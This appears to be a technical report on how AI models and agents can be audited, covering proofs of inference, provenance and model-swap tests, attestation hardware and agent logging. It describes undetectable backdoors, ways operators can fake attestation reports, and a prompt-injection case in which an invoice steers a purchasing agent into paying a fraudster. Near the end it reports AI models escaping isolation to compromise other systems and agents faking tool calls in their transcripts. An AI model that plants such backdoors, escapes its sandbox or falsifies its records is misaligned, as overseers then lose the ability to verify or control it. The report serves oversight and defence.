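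| zkGPT | Inference | 124 million | 22 s | 101 KB | – | 16-core CPU |
| zkLLM | Inference | 124 million | 16 s | 126 KB | – | A100 GPU |
| NanoZK, measured | One layer, a sixth of GPT-2's width | – | 94 s | 6 KB | About 2 s | One CPU |
| NanoZK, projected | Inference | 124 million | 14 min | 83 KB | 6 min | One GPU |
| VRMaaS | Inference on 512 tokens | 8 billion | 206 s | – | 4–5 s | A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | Test score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 18–21 MB | Under 0.5 s | A100 GPU |
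| zkLLMPoT | Test score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | – | Under 0.5 s | A100 GPU |

The zkLLMPoT times are less reliable than they appear because Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on artificial numbers, added up the results, and left out the two to three and a half minutes it takes to commit to one of the smaller models. The VRMaaS times are for complete proofs of real models, but VRMaaS lets the auditor see a few values calculated from the weights and relies on pairings, an elliptic-curve technique that has been in doubt since December 2026.

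The table also shows that proofs of training lag far behind. At Kaizen's speed, one machine would need about 102 days to prove a 10,000-step training run for a network with a thousandth as many weights as Liang and colleagues' largest model. Several machines could share the work if the trainer had saved the weights between steps, but the total computing time would be the same.

### The gap to the largest models

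*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated the readiness of twenty ways to oversee AI models in use. It rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years from being ready. None of the four providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered them, and Ansari estimated that the overhead for the largest models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Cryptographically proven test results got the same rating.

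Proving times have fallen quickly, though. *Sable* (2026), published in November, compares systems by proving time per weight and token. In 2024, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for a model with 13 billion weights. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 for one with 32 billion, or about 15 to 25 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens. A faster GPU accounts for some of this gain, and Sable doesn't hide the weights. But FlashProve, another 2026 system, hides them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per weight used, on a much larger model. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights.

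Better software accounts for much of the progress. The stage of VRMaaS that ties the proof to the committed weights took 3,802 seconds for the largest model in an early version and 198 seconds in a later one, though the two tests were not identical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes substantial work on speeding up proofs with GPUs and purpose-built chips. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial AI services that proves only a sample of the large matrix multiplications and does not need to read the parts of a model that an answer did not use.

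The argument against general use is that proving takes much longer than ordinary inference. An H100 GPU running at 40 per cent of its peak speed reads a prompt in about 0.005 picoseconds per weight per token, so a proof at FlashProve's rate takes roughly a hundred times as long as the computation it covers. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, proving 1,000 tokens would take about a minute on one H100. An AI agent can process a million tokens in a long task, and proving those would take nearly 16 hours. Not everyone has the fastest software, and proving can be much slower without it. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a 32-thread processor needed 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model.

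Ansari's estimate of five to ten years now looks too long for proofs of selected answers, and about right for proofs of everything a large model does. Selected answers may be enough for an audit. If a provider commits to all its answers and an auditor then picks one in a hundred at random for proof, the proofs would roughly double the provider's computing bill. As with spot checks of training, sixty proofs would very probably catch a provider that used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also found full proofs best suited to audits on demand, and recommended sampling or trusted hardware for continuous checking.

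An accident investigation needs proofs of even fewer decisions. If the robot's network makes ten decisions a second, it makes 50 in the last five seconds before the crash. At the speed of VRMaaS, proving all 50 would take about three hours, even for a network with 8 billion weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The commitment fixes the data but doesn't show where they came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authentic, as earlier work on proofs of training does, and excludes attacks in which the developer forges it. An operator could label red lights as green, commit to those labels and produce a valid proof that it trained version 8 on them. ZkAudit doesn't protect against such poisoned data either. An auditor needs other evidence that the recordings are genuine, such as signed statements from whoever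 collected them.

A valid proof can also belong to a different case from the one being audited. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of inference and changed the information attached to it, including the request, the model's commitment and the numerical settings. The proof still passed after all six kinds of substitution because it covered only the calculation. VRMaaS includes these details in the auditor's check, and it rejected every substitution. But its proofs start only after other software has turned the text into numbers. A proof about the robot's network could leave a similar gap between the camera and the network's first layer, where a faulty program might crop the traffic light out of the picture.

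Which model was deployed is the hardest thing to establish. A customer of an online AI service can ask for a proof that ties an answer to the committed weights, but the pedestrian the robot hit received no answer to check. After the crash, the operator can prove that version 8 decides to stop when given the logged camera image. If the robot was still running version 7 on Friday, that proof is valid but irrelevant to the crash. To find out which model was running, the investigator has to examine the robot itself or rely on a report from its hardware.

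## Finding undeclared changes by testing the model

Every method described so far relies on something the operator or a supplier has recorded. An engineer who retrains version 8 on a private machine and copies the result onto the robots may record nothing. Large companies have this problem too. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran on altered standing instructions three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

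An auditor can look for undeclared changes by testing the model itself. If the hash of a robot's model file appears in no log, she can test whether that model was derived from the operator's earlier versions. If the robots use a language model that another company runs, she has no file to hash, but she can test whether the service still answers as it used to.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

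*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of two models at a time. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, often thousands, and swapping two units in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Training starts from random weights, so unit 17 of one model doesn't correspond to unit 17 of a separately trained one. Fine-tuning a model keeps its units in the same positions.

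An auditor can measure the distance between the weights of two models, then shuffle the units of one of them 99 times and measure again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order is as likely as any shuffled one to give the smallest distance, so its chance of doing so is 1 in 100. If it does give the smallest, the p-value is 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. For Meta's language model Llama 2 and its descendant CodeLlama, the p-value was 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles allow. For Llama 2 and its separately trained predecessor, it was 0.98.

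Running many tests produces false alarms. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models, which make 210 pairs, 141 of them unrelated. An auditor who treated every p-value below 0.05 as evidence of descent would wrongly flag about seven of those 141. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.00024. A p-value that low would require at least 4,199 shuffles per pair.

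A quicker test in the same paper needs no shuffling. It matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. It found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. In response, Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test that still detected a descendant after they had retrained any one of its layers from scratch. Its scores behaved like p-values in experiments, but there is no proof that they always will. Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling, so a match between the unknown file and version 8 would not show whether the engineer had started from version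 8 or from version 7.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, used only the models' answers to test whether one model was derived from another. They sent random prompts to both models and counted how often the next token was the same. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test reports descent only if the suspect agrees with its suspected parent significantly more often than with any of a set of control models. In two collections with over 600 models in total, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported descents were real. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real descents.

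In the larger collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descents found from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered the share of correct reports from 95 to 92 per cent, because the test began to pick up resemblances that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With four controls drawn at random from that collection, fewer than 10 per cent of reports were correct. An auditor of delivery robots would therefore need other navigation models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against developers who try to disguise a model's origin.

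A developer that has kept its training data and a record of the data's order can test whether a suspect model derives from its own, using the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models remember recent training examples better than early ones, and a faint trace of the order survives fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues used the same effect to check training logs. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of the training examples, then correlates the results with the examples' positions in the training run. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model can show a correlation only by chance.

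The researchers tested over 40 descendants of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. The method can also work on text alone. This takes several hundred thousand tokens, but a few hundred can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data.

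The test also found an apparently false record. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its pattern of memorization matched the order of the dataset that still contained them (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Researchers were already tracking changes in commercial AI services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same source. The test compares, position by position, replies to the same prompts from a commercial service and from a trusted copy of the model. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the service is probably running something other than the trusted model. Shuffling the replies between the two groups gives a p-value,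 as shuffling the units did above. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77 per cent against quantized models and models that put a hidden mark in their text.

In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

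An auditor can detect changes over time without a trusted copy of the model by comparing a service's replies with its earlier ones. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked these after sending the single letter "x". In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin's team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes 2.2 times a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 times at Chutes. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

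Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes using only the text a service returns. They looked for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that a service set to pick the most likely token sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the service always gives the same answer. An hourly test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so the researchers counted only shifts with at least four stable days on either side. They found eight such shifts among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

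The tied prompts may stop working after a change, and the auditor then has to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for all models.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a poor score does not show what caused it, and that a match with another model's characteristic answers is only supporting evidence.

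Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow or what standing instructions they add. Tests must allow for these differences to avoid false alarms, but doing so can make them miss real changes. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied providers that secretly send one request in ten to a cheaper model. They adapted two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, and calibrated them to tolerate honest settings. With 200 requests, neither test detected any of this fraud. Their own test first corrects for shifts that affect all replies alike, then counts the replies that still look unusual. It caught the fraud at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and flagged none of 26 honest endpoints more than 6.9 per cent of the time. It was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which it almost never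 detected in one setting, and this limits its use for telling consecutive versions apart.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider may also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the genuine model. All these results apply only to the period of the test. An auditor who starts after Friday's crash cannot find out which model answered the robot that day unless somebody was already monitoring the service.

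The table shows how four common alterations affect the tests. Entries with "should" or "may" are inferences from how the tests work.

| Alteration | Comparing weights | Comparing answers with control models | Using the training order | Monitoring a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Descent still visible after very long training | Finds most descendants | Finds most descendants | Can detect a single step, but LoRA is hard to detect |
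| Merging models | Can identify layers taken from another model | May miss a parent whose share is small | Tests included averaged models | Should detect it if the replies change |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Counts the new model as unrelated | May report descent because the answers are similar | May find a weak trace | Should detect a switch to the distilled model |
| Quantization | Descent should remain visible | Descent should usually remain visible | The trace should usually survive | Gao and colleagues' test detects 4-bit and 8-bit versions; *API-TAIL* treats many as honest |

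### A changed file and changed behaviour

Different hashes prove only that two files differ. Reordering the units of version 8 produces a model that has a new hash but makes the same decisions, apart from rounding. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models' replies worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A hash of the weights would not have revealed these faults.

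The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' replies accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their scores on programming tasks differed. One step of fine-tuning can break a tie between two equally likely tokens without any effect that a user would notice, while Liu and Tsai's targeted edit made a model give a wrong answer but was small enough to pass their statistical checks.

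The auditor therefore has to test the behaviour that matters, for instance by running versions 7 and 8 on the same recordings of crossings and examining every case in which only one of them stops. If version 8 makes no dangerous decisions in 3,000 randomly chosen crossings, she can be 95 per cent confident that it makes them in fewer than about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million such crossings, again with no dangerous decisions. Even that many would not reveal a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger.

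### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this problem has no general solution. Their theorem assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, an assumption that every signed release record also depends on. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that lets whoever holds the secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers cannot, with any feasible amount of computation, find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

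Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can also hide a backdoor from testers who have the weights and the training data, so that no feasible inspection can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. This result covers only certain simple models, which are trained on a random transformation of the input. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

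Goldwasser and colleagues call these results decisive against current ways of holding outside trainers to account. That is fair for an auditor who can only query a model, because passing any number of tests does not rule out a backdoor. An auditor who has the file is in a better position, because the general theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from her, and the stronger result covers only the simple models, not deep networks of the kind that would steer a delivery robot. But *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) describes how backdoors in deep networks can stay hidden even from someone with the weights, if the trainer has obfuscated the network, making it unreadable without changing what it computes. None of these proofs covers a backdoor that an engineer plants by adding doctored recordings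 to the training data, a distinction that *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes in its title.

The theorems give auditors a reason to examine how the operator made version 8 as well as how version 8 behaves. Choi and colleagues proposed requiring the operator to compute its random seed from the training data. Under that rule, if a trainer tampers with the random numbers, an honest repeat of the training will not reproduce the trainer's weights.

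## Hardware that reports which software is running

Testing can show how version 8 behaves, but the investigator also needs to know whether the robot had loaded that version when it hit the pedestrian. Remote attestation can provide evidence of this by having the robot's hardware send a distant party a signed report about the loaded software. Since somebody may have changed that software, the report has to come from a part of the machine that the software cannot control.

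### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In a measured boot, each stage first hashes the next one and passes this hash, the measurement, to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip keeps a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it:

new = H(old, measurement)

On the delivery robot, the register could start at r₀ = 0 and change like this:

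```
r₁ = H(r₀, hash of the boot loader)
r₂ = H(r₁, hash of the operating system)
r₃ = H(r₂, hash of the driving program)
r₄ = H(r₃, hash of the model's weights and settings)
```

If an engineer alters the operating system to report false hashes for everything it starts, r₂ will still be wrong, because the boot loader hashes the altered system before starting it. Hiding this would require a measurement that turns the wrong r₂ into the expected r₃, and finding one is infeasible. Nothing measures the code that runs first, so manufacturers put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

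An auditor can then check the robot from a distance:

1. She sends the robot a random number that she has never used before.
2. The chip signs the register's value, her number and a count of the robot's restarts, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The robot sends her the result with a list of all the measurements.
3. She checks the signature, her number, and the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key.
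4. She recomputes the register from the list and compares each measurement with the approved hashes.

The list saves work when several versions are in use. With three approved boot loaders, four operating systems, five driving programs and two models, the register could have 120 acceptable values, but the auditor needs only 14 hashes.

Without the random number, the operator could save a good report on Thursday and send it again on Friday. Trail of Bits, a security company, found this fault in the system that runs AI features for the messaging app WhatsApp. The server's report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's device, according to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) says the fault was one of 28 problems,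 eight of them severe, and that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, addressed them all before launch.

A restart clears the register, so a report requested on Saturday may describe only what the robot loaded after the crash. The city could require a report every morning before the robots leave the depot. If the robot had missed Wednesday's update, Thursday's report would contain the hash of version 7. If Friday morning's report and one from after the crash have the same restart count, the robot did not restart in between. The later report then lists every model the robot loaded that day, as long as the driving program measures each model before using it. If the robot installed version 8 and then went back to version 7, the list would contain both hashes in the order it loaded them.

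### Trusted execution environments

Someone with administrator rights can still alter a program in memory after the boot process has measured it. A trusted execution environment makes this much harder by isolating a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. At each start, the processor creates a key that software cannot read and uses it to encrypt the program's memory. It also signs a hash of what it loaded into the environment. Early versions protected single programs, while newer ones such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

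Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, which this protection did not originally cover. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it now extends to NVIDIA's recent server GPUs. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs. The auditor receives two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

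She also needs to know that her connection ends inside the environment she has checked. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the environment create a new pair of keys when it starts and include the public key in its report. Data encrypted with that key is readable only inside the environment.

The owner of a model can use the same report to control where the model runs. The owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only to machines whose reports match an approved list. Microsoft offers this kind of key release in its Azure cloud. A proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, would put the conditions for release in a file that accompanies the model. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). If a robot maker released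 version 8 this way, the key server's log would also show which robots had been able to open it.

The protected GPUs in the tests below are made for data centres, so a robot that runs its model on board will probably have to rely on measured boot and a security chip. A robot that sends its camera images to a remote model could use the full protection for the remote part.

### Knowing which hash to expect

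A genuine report may contain a hash that the auditor has never seen. Asking the operator what it stands for would mean relying on the operator's word again.

With reproducible builds, which Trask and colleagues recommend, an auditor can compute the expected hash from public source code. Not every auditor has to do this, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

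Old firmware needs a separate check. Researchers have published ways to extract encryption keys from outdated versions of AMD's firmware, and a compromised machine could falsely report that its firmware is up to date. WhatsApp addressed this by reading the firmware version from a certificate signed by AMD and rejecting old versions.

A journal program called solstone combines these checks before it sends private text to a model in Microsoft's cloud. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the program on the user's device verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, the GPU's evidence, and a fresh signed record of what the machine booted. It compares them with expected values built into its own open-source release, so the company behind solstone can't change what the program accepts without publishing a new release. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

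The delivery robot's expected hashes, including the hash of the quantized model, would come from the signed release records for version 8, ideally through a public log.

### Audits inside protected hardware

An outside tester often wants to keep her test questions secret, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. A protected environment can hold both, and its report can identify the exact model and test that produced the score.

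Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit in three steps:

1. If the model has to be quantized, the environment does the conversion and signs the hashes of both versions. Outsiders can then accept the smaller file without repeating the conversion, which Liu and Tsai found so difficult.
2. The developer and the auditor load the encrypted model and the encrypted test into a fresh environment. It runs the test and signs the score with the hashes of the model, the test data and the test program. The result goes into a transparency log.
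3. When the model enters service, another environment fetches these records and refuses to run a model with a different hash.

The paper's prototype ran a quantized Llama model with 8 billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU support. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.

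Google has since tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a protected environment with an H100 GPU in its cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. The benchmark developer MLCommons supplied the safety questions from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret test of harmful content. Both sides checked the hardware's report, uploaded their encrypted material and approved the code before it ran. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

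The trial fell short of the design in three ways. Parts of Gemini's software were proprietary and would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the environment's operating system, because its build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report, although the model being tested was Google's. Trask and colleagues list all three as work for later versions.

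The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the trial, to develop evaluations that keep models and test data confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the trial. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a higher overhead on the same type of machine in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai works in this field, found a lower overhead on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips after tuning the software.

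| Test | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Processor only | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Wang and colleagues, two language models | One H100 | 18–21% more tokens a second without protection; first token 22–28% later with it |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | One to eight B200s | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, badly configured | B200 | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

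In protected mode, the GPU calculates almost as fast as usual, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode instead of 3.45. Their test program sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, so each step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Training on several GPUs remains slow because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

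Even the highest overhead measured on GPUs is far below the roughly hundredfold overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, but a proof does not require trust in a chip maker.

### Who offers it today

Remote attestation is now available to ordinary cloud customers. Microsoft rents out protected machines with AMD processors and H100 GPUs, and in February 2026 it added a generation that uses Intel's TDX (simranparkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*). Google Cloud offers TDX with NVIDIA GPUs, and Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves. A robot maker could rent any of these to run a model whose identity outsiders can check.

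Several consumer AI services also use it, mainly to keep users' data private:

- Apple's Private Cloud Compute has run on Apple's own chips since 2024. In June 2026 the company extended it to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple publishes the programs for inspection and keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in use. For the most sensitive components, the evidence has to come from at least two independent vendors' hardware.
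- WhatsApp's Private Processing makes the user's device compare the server's measurements with a third party's log before it connects, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Cloudflare keeps this log, which also holds hashes of the model's prompts, as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains. In its full assessment, NCC Group (2025) warned that complete verification would require all files to be open and covered by attestation.
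- Google's Private AI Compute publishes hashes of its server programs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists outside inspection of the attestation evidence only as a plan for later releases.

Anthropic describes similar protection for its Claude models as research in progress.

An auditor should check exactly what a service measures. Google's ledger, for instance, lists programs, and a program's hash does not identify the model weights the program loads unless the program was built to accept only those weights or to measure them too.

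### When the machine's owner is the party under audit

Everything so far depends on the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues note that the reports lose their value if the secrets inside a chip leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each outsider can choose which report to believe. But the weights and the test are then exposed if any one of these systems fails.

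The machine's owner is a more immediate concern. In studies published in 2025, researchers with physical access to server hardware extracted its attestation signing keys, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel's notice on this work, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes, for the same reason.

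This position is reasonable for the customers the technology was designed for. A bank that rents a protected machine worries about faulty software and curious administrators, while the cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own hardware. In an audit, the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine and be able to work on it undisturbed. If it extracted the key, it could sign a report that version 8 was running while the machine ran something else. Allen and colleagues conclude that a machine's physical surroundings must be assessed separately, because the report contains no evidence about them. In Google's trial, the company under test also owned the machines, so AVERI had to trust it not to attack them.

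Robots spend every night in the operator's depot, so their audits can't use the simplest remedy available for models on servers, which is a data centre whose owner has no stake in the result. But tampering would usually leave physical damage, as it would with Shavit's chips that log training. An inspector could open a random sample of robots to look for it, and the investigator should have the damaged robot's chip examined before she relies on the chip's reports. This may not be enough against a capable state. Ansari rated none of the twenty oversight methods in his study adequate when such a state runs the model itself.

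A dishonest operator may not need to attack the chip. Research in 2026 showed that a valid report may describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection, according to SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The operator could keep one compliant robot in the depot and pass off its reports as coming from another on the street. To prevent this, the city could record the public key of each robot's chip when it licenses the robot, much as Apple lists its hardware, and accept a report only if it carries that robot's key.

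### What happens after loading

A measurement describes a program at the moment it is loaded. Trask and colleagues note that if the environment still allows remote login, an administrator could change the code after the hardware has signed the hash. Protected systems therefore run modified operating systems without remote login, keyboard or screen. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if an AI model tampered with its own weights or restrictions, the hash would stop matching and the system would halt. That would require the system to keep measuring itself while it runs, since a hash taken at loading does not change afterwards.

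The delivery robot's report would omit a new speed level sent by remote command unless the driving program extended the register with every new setting. The report would not reveal a flaw in the approved software either, and an attacker who exploits one can change the robot's behaviour without changing any measured file.

Schnabl and colleagues' design also produces a signed report for each answer, which binds the hashes of the model, the input and the output to the audit score. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such reports in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had been properly audited. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would produce 36,000 reports an hour. The report from just before Friday's crash could show that version 8 received a certain camera image and decided to stop, but not that the image was accurate or that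 the brakes worked.

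## Records of what robots and AI agents did

An airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data, which investigators read after a crash to find out what the aircraft did. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots, an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

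On the delivery robot, the box would hold the last camera image before Friday's crash, the network's output, the command to the brakes and the wheel speeds that followed. If the output was to stop but the wheels kept turning, the fault was probably in the brakes or their control software, not in version 8.

A delivery robot's data usually survive its accidents, so the greater risk is that the operator will read and edit them before anyone else sees them. Flight recorders, by contrast, have to be built to survive fire and impact. Much of the 2026 work on preventing such edits concerns AI agents, which act by sending requests to other programs. Software can copy these requests exactly, whereas a robot's recorder has to rely on sensors.

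### One payment from instruction to receipt

Suppose the robot operator also uses an AI agent to buy spare parts. The workshop manager tells it to order 40 wheels from the usual supplier for at most €2,000. The agent reads the supplier's invoice, but a fraudster has added a new account number and a hidden instruction to use it, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent submits a request to a payment program to send €1,840 to that account. Another program checks the request against the company's spending rules and allows the payment because it is below the limit. The bank confirms the transfer.

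An investigator would need these details:

| Field | Entry for this payment | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | The model's name and version, and the hash of its standing instructions | Repeating the decision with the same model |
| Inputs | The manager's message, the invoice's hash and its source | Finding the hidden instruction |
| Tool call | The amount and account the agent proposed, and those the payment program sent | Seeing whether anything changed in between |
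| Authority | The manager's order, the rule that allowed the payment and any human approval | Judging whether the agent exceeded its powers |
| Result | The bank's confirmation or error message | Finding out whether the money moved |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides similar information into eight fields, one of which identifies any other agent that requested the action. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry.

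The model's version can be hard to establish. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) provides one field for the model the operator requested and another for the model that answered. Both are optional, and an operator using a commercial service usually knows only what the provider reports.

A single entry marked "payment approved" would also hide several different events. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, therefore uses four kinds of signed record. For the wheels, they would show:

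- Decision: the rules program allowed the payment.
- Control: the order went out to the payment program, or the payment program received it.
- Execution: the payment program reported that it had made the transfer, that the transfer had failed, or that it had held it back.
- Effect: somebody saw on the bank statement that €1,840 had left the account.

None of these records proves that the next event happened. The control and execution records contain hashes of the authorised and executed actions, so an investigator can tell whether someone changed the account number after approval. But in the invoice fraud the hashes would match, because the rules program had approved the fraudster's account. Abak also stresses that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report.

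### Who writes the entry

An agent shouldn't write its own record. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor could not have relied on those transcripts alone to establish what the agents did.

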